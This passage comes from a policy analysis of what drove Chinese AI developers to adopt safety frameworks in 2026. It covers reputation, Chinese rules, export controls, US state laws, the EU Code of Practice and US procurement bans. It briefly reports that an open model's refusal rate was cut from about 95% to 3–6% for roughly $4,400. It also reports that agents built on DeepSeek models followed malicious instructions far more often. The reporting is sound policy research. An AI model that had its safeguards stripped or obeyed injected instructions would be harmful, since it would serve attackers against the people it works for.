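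| Tencent launches Hy4 after outside tests | 4 November | 26 days | 8 days |
| Concordia AI publishes the assessment DeepSeek commissioned | 26 November | 48 days | 30 days |
| DeepSeek publishes its policy | 3 December | 55 days | 37 days |

Fangcun's findings cannot have caused Moonshot's curbs, which came first. SemiAnalysis's count is also an unlikely cause, because Moonshot would have struggled to filter its data, train the model and measure the result in 15 days. The count might have affected how much Moonshot said about work it had already done.

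DeepSeek's assessment could have been a response to Fangcun, since a month may be enough for a hurried evaluation. But Concordia AI compared DeepSeek's model with Kimi K3, which suggests that it started earlier, because K3.1 Pro had been available through Moonshot's API since 24 October. An evaluator choosing comparison models in November would probably have wanted the newer one, unless the older one was cheaper or more convenient. Concordia AI does not give the commission date on the assessment's page.

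The policy fits the reputational explanation best, but critics publish so often that most decisions will come soon after a bad report. Axios covered the Index, which gave DeepSeek an F, on 7 July. Of the 149 days from then until 3 December, 117 fell within two months of the Index or the SemiAnalysis count, so a policy published on a random day would have had a 79% chance of seeming to be a response to one of them. Even if criticism were certain to make DeepSeek act within two months, the timing would, by Bayes' rule, raise an observer's belief in that explanation from 50% to only 56%.

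There were other pressures in the same weeks. China published draft export controls on AI hacking tools in mid-October, DeepSeek was seeking investors, cyberattacks were increasing, and OpenAI announced on 18 November that it had paused some training. The SemiAnalysis count also covered nine companies, and Baidu, ByteDance and StepFun are not known to have changed anything. If embarrassment was the cause, it worked on only some of the companies that had the same reason to feel it.

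DeepSeek gives a different reason in the policy summary, which cites a growing body of research suggesting that frontier models may already pose systemic risks. This explanation attributes the policy to learning from evidence. But a company worried about its image would be unlikely to admit it, so such statements can't show whether reputation played a part.

Dated records would help much more. The contract with Concordia AI would show whether DeepSeek ordered the assessment before 27 October, and early drafts of the policy would show whether the work began before July. Moonshot's training logs would show when it decided to filter the data. If either company sells shares, its prospectus may show what investors asked about safety. Interviewers could ask staff separately who first proposed each measure, what objections colleagues raised, and whose reaction they discussed. They should also ask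 what safety work the company did without ever planning to publish it.

### Safety as diplomatic standing

The Chinese government has its own reason to want a reputation for safety. It presents itself as a partner that shares technology and takes the risks seriously, at a time when the US government is wary of multilateral bodies. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, followed in 2024 by a plan to help other countries build AI capacity and in 2025 by a Global AI Governance Action Plan. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China's premier had proposed a year earlier.

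Some safety work is aimed almost entirely at foreign audiences. In 2025 AI Frontiers found that CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its founding document nonetheless called for early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

Chinese companies' restraint supports the government's case, and state media publicize it. The *Global Times* article by Ma quotes an academic, Liu Wei, who sees the new release limits as proof of Chinese companies' "transparency and responsibility". But a commentary listed beside the article dismisses the Anthropic chief executive's call for a global slowdown as self-interested. Chinese developers can therefore expect praise at home for precautions that the same newspaper might call self-interested if an American company took them.

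Diplomacy probably did not cause the precautions. The 29 countries signed in July, before Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 and well before the autumn decisions, so they did not need to see any of these precautions before signing. The diplomatic benefit also goes mainly to the state. A developer gains only if officials reward it, or if foreign buyers trust it more despite American hostility to Chinese models.

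### Are symbolic promises worth having?

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Beijing stands to gain diplomatically even if its engagement has been "more performative than substantive". They want Washington to compete for influence over AI rules, so they have a reason to stress how well the Chinese approach is working. But their point also applies to companies. If an announcement earns most of the credit, a developer has little reason to pay for the tests that should follow.

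The Index gives some support to this view. The institute says the companies without frameworks could raise their grades in that domain slightly by signing safety commitments, which one reviewer called "generic and used only as a reference".

The usual reply is that a public promise gives critics something to hold a company to. Some Chinese companies had signed the Seoul Commitments, so AI Frontiers could report in 2025 that none of them had fulfilled those commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had written down the conditions under which they would pause, so the Index's reviewers could accuse them of changing those conditions. DeepSeek has now promised a model card, with a summary of its safety tests, for every general-purpose model it releases, so anyone will be able to see if the next model lacks one.

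Holding a company to a promise works only if breaking it has consequences, and so far the consequences have been small. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a B- in the edition that criticised its retreat from its commitments, because the rest of its framework was still more detailed than any other company's. Criticism of broken promises can also discourage companies from making promises. Moonshot signed neither the Seoul nor the AIIA Commitments, so nobody can accuse it of breaking either.

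Specific promises are more useful than vague ones, and outsiders can check DeepSeek's promise of model cards far more easily than its promise of a safety margin for its most capable models.

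## What do home governments require?

California can fine a large AI developer for breaking the promises in its safety framework. China has no equivalent law, although it began requiring checks before release in August 2023, a month before Anthropic published the first such framework. The Chinese checks mainly concern the content a model produces for the public, and only marginally what someone could do with its help.

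### Registration and assessment in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, set the basic rules in its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The rules apply to services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which presumably includes any popular chatbot. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a provider must register its model and pass a security assessment before launch. It must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects people's rights, and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

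The detailed criteria come from the national standard that the China Media Project cited as evidence of political control. It includes a bank of test questions and lists 31 risks under content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Officially the standard is only a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would have to satisfy the regulator in some other way.

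A model could therefore pass even if it gave a novice real help with a pathogen, as long as no test question covered the subject. The rules also exclude models that a company does not offer to the public, so MiniMax probably needed no assessment for its internal code-breaking model.

Zhang and colleagues still think the system could be useful against severe risks. Chinese regulators already have a legal checkpoint before release and are used to setting numerical pass marks, so they could add tests for catastrophic risks without building a new institution. The researchers recommend that regulators add these tests and require frontier developers to maintain a safety framework. They made the second recommendation in June 2026 because no Chinese rule required such a framework, and no such rule is known to have followed by December.

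Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that after the binding rules on generative AI, China's internet regulator preferred to work through yearly guidance from its standards committee, TC260, rather than rush to write more binding rules. In April 2026 the regulator and four other agencies did issue a binding rule, but it covered AI companions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says the final text was softer overall than the draft but stricter on protecting children.

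### Guidance on severe risks

TC260's guidance does cover catastrophic risks. In September 2025 the committee and China's national computer emergency team published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its use, and wider effects on society. The risks it lists include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and misuse of open-source models. The framework acknowledges that during training models pick up knowledge that has both peaceful and military uses, and warns of losing control over knowledge of "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons".

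The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, pointed out that the document is not binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The document grades risk by the setting in which people use a system, the scale of use and the system's level of intelligence. This suits a hospital or power company choosing a product, but is less suitable for a developer of open weights because it cannot know the setting when it publishes the model.

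Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework replaced this text on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260 kept the earlier structure, with separate advice for those who develop, deploy, operate and use AI, and a long appendix on managing the risks of agents. TC260 calls innovation the first priority and risk prevention the starting point and goal, so a developer could cite the document to support either releasing or delaying a model.

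China has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 puts AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September define four severity levels for generative AI incidents, such as AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering. They advise companies to monitor and prepare for emergencies, but don't specify what test result should stop a release.

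The authorities can move quickly without such a rule. In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data, and regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. But they restricted only its users, and only after the software was public. That approach works for an agent that deletes its owner's files, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using a downloaded model to attack someone else.

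In July 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began building a safety benchmark, and a research centre under the ministry was recruiting companies and experts to help, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The benchmark will score content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard also has 31 risks in five categories, so the ministry is probably turning that list into a shared test. Testers will try to jailbreak the models, which is relevant to misuse, but none of the six dimensions measures whether a model could help with a weapon.

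Officials could have made a different choice. In its 2025 tests of 15 Chinese models, CAICT had already looked at how often people without professional training could get complete attack code.

### Does DeepSeek's ethics committee come from the ethics rules?

Much of China's official guidance on AI ethics is voluntary. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists governance principles from 2019, a code of ethics from 2021 and TC260 guidelines from May 2026 as non-mandatory. But the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which ten government and scientific bodies issued in 2023, are binding. An organisation that does ethically sensitive AI work must set up an ethics committee with at least seven members, including a chair, vice-chairs and people from outside the organisation. Outside experts must also conduct a second review of some projects, including AI systems that can mobilise public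 opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions affecting safety or health.

DeepSeek's AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee has the same minimum size and officers as these rules specify. The company could have chosen many other names and sizes for a body that approves model releases, so it very probably based the committee on the rules.

The rules explain much less about what the committee does. They do not require a company to compare its model with the best open and closed models in the world, or to obtain approval before publishing weights, so DeepSeek seems to have given a familiar Chinese institution a job that the law doesn't require. The rules had also been in force for three years when DeepSeek announced its policy, though the industry ministry's August 2025 draft, which is specific to AI, may have given it a more recent reason to act. Based on the published description,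 the committee might not meet the 2023 requirements, because DeepSeek draws the members from its own management and teams and "can" invite outsiders but doesn't have to.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. The others are in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026).

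Two of the AI entries directly concern hacking. Companies could not export technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would need a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. A commerce ministry spokesperson told the website of the state news agency Xinhua that malware generators could be used against critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, and could endanger China and humanity in general if non-state groups obtained them.

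For restricted AI technology, the treatment depends on how it reaches a foreign user.

| Route to a foreign user | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Website, app, API or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
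| Other local deployment abroad | Export licence |
| Technology already public | Outside the controls |

The exemption for hosted services makes sense for safety, because the developer can still filter requests and close accounts. The treatment of open releases does not make sense for safety, because a company would need a licence to install a restricted model for one foreign bank but would get permission to give the same model to everyone almost as soon as it filed the form. The bank's copy is far easier to trace. The ministries seem to have written most of the catalogue to protect valuable technology and a few entries to prevent misuse, which would also explain why the catalogue includes solar panels.

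The ban on malware technology could matter more for open weights, depending on how officials interpret it. A ban only on tools built to produce malware would have little effect on ordinary developers. But if it also covers general models that can write malware when asked, a developer might have to remove that ability before publishing the weights.

The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the controls were not known to be final by early December. Exporters have still had to register certain transfers since 16 October, and must keep doing so until the revised catalogue takes effect. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. Both companies already had foreign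 users. They therefore met the new trade rule within six days of its start, but the account did not mention a safety test.

### California and New York

American law on frontier models comes mainly from the states. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Zhang and colleagues, the framework must explain how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if a model exceeds a threshold. The dangers include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developer's control. A developer has 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

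New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same text as California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $3 million for repeated violations, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

The duty to follow a published framework addresses decoupling directly, because a company that promises a test and then skips it breaks the law. But the company still writes its own framework, and the law apparently doesn't prevent it from adopting a weaker one later. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect.

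The fines are also small. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. In the simple adoption rule, the expected penalty P would add very little by itself. Legal duties can have other effects. A company's lawyers may insist on compliance whatever the fine, and a violation would give journalists and investors a clear fact to cite.

President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 against state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress.

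### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, not only future systems. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term that way, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

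On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the Accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Bengio and colleagues found that few outsiders check the frameworks, and outside audits would fill that gap. But companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may start work without knowing what to check. Because the Accord is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline faces no fine, only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

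| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What a developer must do | Severe risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Register and pass an assessment before launching a public service | Hardly any |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Voluntary guidance | Nothing compulsory | Several, including loss of control |
| China's new export controls | Draft, with temporary registration in force | Register certain transfers abroad | Mainly hacking |
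| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Publish a framework and implement it | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, first deadline 31 December | Form a safety team and hire an auditor | Depends on standards not yet due |

### Two paths to regulation

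Western frameworks began as voluntary company documents, though some supporters always hoped legislators would take them up. The writer Holden Karnofsky, for example, argued that voluntary if-then commitments could serve as prototypes for regulation. The European Union and California then turned the practice into law. Starting with voluntary commitments let companies find out what was workable before anyone could penalise them, but it also gave them great influence over what the law would require.

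In China, the state was involved from the beginning. The industry ministry guides the alliance behind the AIIA Commitments, and the internet regulator guides TC260. Zhang and colleagues cite Chinese scholars who describe a general shift from "soft law first" to combinations of soft and hard law. An earlier AIIA pledge ended in binding rules, so Chinese developers have good reason to read voluntary guidance as an early draft of their future obligations.

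Companies still have some say in regulation. Staff from DeepSeek and Alibaba helped write a *Science* article that describes six pillars of Chinese AI regulation, including exemptions for open source. The article praises the system as friendly to innovation and openness, and calls for a single AI law to make it clearer. By October 2026, several groups of Chinese experts had proposed such laws, but none was in force.

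The White House arranged joint promises from American companies in 2023 and 2026, much as the Chinese ministry did through the AIIA in 2024. The two countries differ more in what they made compulsory first. China began with rules on content and has left severe risks to guidance, while California required developers to publish their plans for severe risks but let them choose the limits. China also requires official clearance before a public service launches, which California does not, but no known Chinese rule makes that clearance depend on whether the model could help with a biological weapon.

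### Compliance, anticipation or neither?

DeepSeek and MiniMax complied with the export rule when they registered. None of the safety measures that Chinese developers announced between August and December was compulsory in this way. No known rule required Z.ai to stage its release, Moonshot to filter its training data, or DeepSeek to test for loss of control.

Chinese developers could have been anticipating rules. In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported warnings from policy analysts that a regulatory shift might be imminent. The same month, according to AsiaOne, Chinese authorities talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) adds that the commerce ministry led the consultations. So some leading developers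 had about three months' notice of the October draft.

MiniMax's behavior best fits the idea that developers anticipate their government's rules. It reserved M4's strongest hacking abilities for approved institutions in China. The draft export controls also distinguish between domestic and foreign users, and cover the same kind of ability. But MiniMax went further than the draft required, since it could have sold those abilities to foreigners through its API without an export licence. It may have expected a stricter final version, or it may not have wanted strangers to have a tool that had attacked its own systems.

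Moonshot is a weaker case. It announced the changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro only eight days after the draft appeared, too soon for the draft itself to have prompted the filtering. It might have heard about the plans in July, although no report names it among the companies consulted. The changes would also have been a poor way to avoid the controls, because K3.1 Pro was still good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and an official could easily have called it a vulnerability-discovery tool. The aim that AsiaOne quotes was tied to the frontier of hacking ability, whereas the draft controls cover particular technologies regardless of where the frontier is.

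Z.ai had the clearest warning, since it took part in the July talks, and it announced the staged release of GLM-5.3 within weeks. But the talks concerned foreign access to advanced models, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that Z.ai had made the model's weights available to download. The export draft may have encouraged publication, because technology that is already public would fall outside the final controls. A developer that expects this exemption has a reason to publish before the rules take effect, so anticipating regulation can make developers less cautious as well as more cautious.

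DeepSeek took the form of its committee from Chinese rules, but the rest of its policy does not look like an attempt to match the regulator's guidance. It leaves out nuclear and missile weapons, which Framework 2.0 lists alongside chemical and biological ones, and its red lines come from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Zhang and colleagues also cite a report that DeepSeek had already tested its models for self-replication and hacking without publishing the results. No rule required those tests, and unpublished results could not have improved the company's image, so concern about the risks is a more natural explanation.

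DeepSeek may also have hoped to prevent a strict rule on open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that China may introduce different levels of control for them. Any company that depends on publishing weights would want those controls to be light. A policy that defends openness but lets a committee refuse a release would be useful to show officials considering a ban. Beijing has reasons to be persuaded. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and talent, and may bring business to China's cloud providers.

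Anticipation of government rules is hard to rule out entirely, because Chinese officials have warned about so many dangers that almost any precaution would match one of them. The final export catalogue may allow a better test. If it clearly exempts general-purpose models and Moonshot still filters cyber data out of its next model, fear of export controls cannot be the main reason for the filtering.

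## Does the wish to sell abroad drive adoption?

The European Union can set conditions for offering a model to Europeans, even though it can't tell a company in Hangzhou how to train one. Bradford argued in her 2020 book on the Brussels effect that such conditions often change what companies do everywhere. A toy maker that has to remove a chemical from toys sold in Europe may remove it from all its toys, because two production lines cost more than one. This can happen without a treaty or any other government passing the same rule.

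She listed five conditions for the effect:

1. a market so large that companies will not give it up
2. a regulator with the staff and powers to enforce its rules
3. rules stricter than those elsewhere
4. targets that cannot move out of reach, such as consumers (investors' money can go elsewhere)
5. a product that companies cannot easily make in different versions for different markets

### How far AI models meet the conditions

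With about 450 million people, the EU is large enough to attract any company that sells subscriptions or charges for an API. A developer that gives its weights away has less to lose there. Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese models, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither had paid the developers anything. European companies can also use open models without paying. A developer that lost its European downloads might lose attention and future customers, but very little current income.

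The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model and fine the provider. These powers are strong against a company with offices and bank accounts in Europe. A company with neither might ignore a fine, leaving exclusion from the market as the real penalty. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model, but this would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

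The third condition is the easiest to meet, since China's binding rules hardly cover severe risks.

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a model on the European market, so a developer can avoid it by withholding the model from that market, but not by moving its head office. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model released in November 2024, excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. Tencent presumably judged that European users who paid nothing were not worth the legal risk.

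The fifth condition depends on the form of release. A company can change a hosted service country by country, and a government can block it. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek's use of Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads the next month, and downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy terms for Korean users. So DeepSeek has changed its practice to keep a foreign market, at least on privacy, but it was able to limit the change to that market.

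Downloaded weights are the same file in Milan and Shanghai. Tencent's licence limits who may lawfully use the file, but it cannot prevent others from using it. Any safety measure that a developer builds into the weights therefore reaches every country where they are used, as does the benefit of testing them before release. Developers can, however, limit filters, identity checks and incident reports to certain countries.

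If European rules influence Chinese developers through the market, the influence should therefore appear more in how they train and test open models than in how they run their services abroad, because open weights meet Bradford's fifth condition, non-divisibility, better than hosted services do. But open weights are a weaker fit for her first condition, market size, because their developers earn the least from European users.

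### What European law requires

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add others. The provider must evaluate the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties unless the model has systemic risk.

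Some strong Chinese models have fallen below the threshold. Researchers usually estimate training compute as six calculations per active parameter per token of training text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, released in December 2024. By that method, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, a third of the threshold. A successor with twice the active parameters and twice the text would have exceeded it.

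The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition, reproduces the ten commitments in the code's safety and security chapter. Signatories write a safety framework and notify the AI Office of it. They identify and analyse each systemic risk, judge whether it is acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead. Before placing a model on the market, they send the AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance, and companies that have not signed it must still obey the Act.

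The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A well-funded start-up with a turnover below €500 million therefore faces a maximum of €15 million, far more than California's $1 million.

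The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no Chinese developers, and none appears to have signed since. Chinese developers are not alone in this, since Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### DeepSeek's policy beside the European Code

DeepSeek's policy nevertheless resembles the Code in several places, most closely on security. Signatories of the Code promise to protect their models and infrastructure against systemic risks that could arise from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". In 程's account, DeepSeek makes the same promise about systemic risks that could arise from unauthorised release, unauthorised access or the theft of model parameters. Both documents list the three threats in the same order and use the legal term "systemic risks".

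| Subject | European Code | DeepSeek's policy | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Unauthorised release, unauthorised access, theft | The same three, in the same order | Nearly identical |
| Sources of risk | Include a model's capabilities, its tendencies and the tools it can reach | Capabilities, tendencies, available resources and the setting | Close |
| Named risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Close, with two omissions |
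| Comparison with open models | A model weaker than one that anyone can download needs no protection from theft | A model weaker than the best open one faces the lightest release conditions | Same comparison, different purpose |
| Safety margin | Part of every decision on whether a risk is acceptable | A condition for publishing weights in the top tier | Narrower |
| Publication | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | A 12-page summary, and a model card for each release | Close |
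| Reports to a regulator | Framework, model reports and serious incidents | None reported | Absent |

The row on sources of risk relies on 刘's account, in which DeepSeek explains that systemic risk does not come from ability alone. A Chinese developer could have reached that view without Europe's help, since researchers everywhere distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. The wording of the security clause is much harder to explain that way. The clause also suits DeepSeek less well than it suits OpenAI or Anthropic, because a company that publishes its weights needs to guard them only until publication. This poor fit makes copying more likely, though the clause will become more useful if DeepSeek starts withholding its strongest models.

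The comparison with open models could also have a European source. The Code's reason for such a comparison is that guarding a model is pointless if a thief could download a better one. But OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is at least as likely a source, because OpenAI, like DeepSeek, was deciding on a release.

DeepSeek's list of risks suggests Chinese influence. Like version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, starts with cyber offence and puts manipulation before loss of control. The Code starts with weapons and puts loss of control second. A sample framework hosted by METR (2025) starts with cyber offence and weapons, followed by loss of control and then manipulation. Four items have 24 possible orders, so the shared order adds some evidence to that of the shared omission.

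DeepSeek's staff therefore seem to have taken their list of dangers from Shanghai, and the security clause and the term "systemic risk" from Europe. They could have done this without reading the Code itself, by using METR's Chinese sample framework, and the drafters in Shanghai could also have used European material. Shared sources could explain why both lists include hacking and biology, but they don't explain the wording on security well.

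### Does borrowed wording show a wish to sell in Europe?

A developer might borrow from the Code because it wants to comply, or because the Code was a convenient model for a first policy. The second reason would be emulation, which doesn't depend on a wish to sell abroad.

The omissions suggest emulation more than a wish to sell in Europe. The Code requires every signatory to assess radiological and nuclear risks as well as chemical and biological ones, so a lawyer preparing for a European inspection probably wouldn't have cut the first two. According to 程, DeepSeek plans to monitor public reports and research about its released models and to take complaints through a published contact. 程 mentions no promise to report incidents to an authority. A company could comply with the Act without following the Code, but DeepSeek would still have to report serious incidents involving any model that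 the Act treats as systemic.

The timing fits either account. The policy came out four months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, about as long as a company might take to write one. But DeepSeek had been serving Europeans for well over a year before that, and it faced many other pressures during those four months.

Market access does not seem to be the main cause of adoption. If it were, the developer with the most to gain abroad should have adopted a safety framework first. That developer is arguably Alibaba, which still has no known framework. Alibaba sells cloud computing in Europe, and USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises Congress on China, found that Alibaba's Qwen models had the largest family of derived models on Hugging Face.

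The AI Office could largely settle the question by disclosing whether DeepSeek has sent it the full policy. The Code expects signatories to give the Office their full framework and to publish a summary where necessary, and DeepSeek has published only a summary. If the Office also has the full policy, access to the European market would become a leading explanation for DeepSeek's policy.

### American restrictions and what they depend on

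In the United States, the federal government has acted mainly as a buyer. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's technology and remove it from their systems. The ban covers other companies' services built with DeepSeek but not private use (Udinmwen, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026). The order, dated 24 July 2026, cites the risk to sensitive information (EconoTimes, *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems*, 2026), and *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) adds the risk of malware. DeepSeek could not get the ban lifted by testing its models for help with biological weapons, because such tests don't address either risk.

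On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, on Homeland Security and on the Chinese Communist Party, published a joint report that would go much further. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model platform over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the report. Downloads are a rough measure, because one company may download a model many times and another may never run it. The committees' three case studies say more about actual use:

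- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one might take six months.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only when an independent developer identified it.

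The committees cite quality as well as low prices and easy customisation. In the ranking they used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for tracing where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

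Some of their evidence concerns safety. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. According to Bot Mutiny, the committee's report also describes how someone reduced that model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. A developer that filtered its training data, as Moonshot did, could partly answer this criticism.

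But the restrictions would not depend on that answer. An attacker could also strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model, and the chairmen want the United States to produce more of those. The committees accept that running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, but they would still bar Chinese models from sensitive work. The remaining concern is who made the model. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry into the models' origin, data and training, and into possible distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Federal agencies accuse six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and adopting a safety framework would not rebut that accusation.

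A bill in Congress would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In the Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts dismissed the House inquiry as politically driven. Developers who agree with them will see little point in publishing safety tests to satisfy Washington.

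In the simple adoption rule, M is the value of the customers a developer gains by adopting a practice. If the US government excludes DeepSeek whether or not it runs dangerous-capability evaluations, federal buyers add nothing to M. The proposed waivers and government evaluations could change this if officials granted waivers to models that did well in the government evaluations. A careful developer would then gain some access to federal buyers, though only through a narrow exception.

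Safety could also matter indirectly, by weakening the case for wider bans. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. It also objects to the models' growing ideological alignment with the Communist Party. Better training could remove the first objection but not the second, since Chinese law requires developers to uphold the party's values.

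### Do business customers ask for safety documents?

Most American companies remain free to use Chinese models, so private buyers could demand what the government does not. But no business is publicly known to have made a dangerous-capability evaluation a condition of using a Chinese model. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert, told Smalley that companies "ignore security and safety issues" to get a lower initial cost. He works for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which takes a hard line on China, but the reasons the committees found for companies' choices are consistent with his view.

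At the prices Fortune reported, a company that generates a billion output tokens a month would pay $15,000 a month for Kimi K3 and $50,000 for Anthropic's Fable, so choosing Kimi K3 would save it $420,000 a year. A safety document would have to be worth a lot to the buyer to outweigh that saving.

Business customers usually have little direct reason to demand safeguards against severe risks, because the harm would fall on someone else. DoorDash loses nothing directly if a stranger uses the same weights to attack a hospital, but it has far more reason to care whether its own agent obeys a malicious message or writes insecure code. The House report cites research which found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, and a business customer might well pay to avoid that defect. Commercial demand is therefore more likely to spread tests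 of reliability and computer security than tests for biological weapons, much as the AIIA Commitments emphasise performance in fields such as healthcare and finance.

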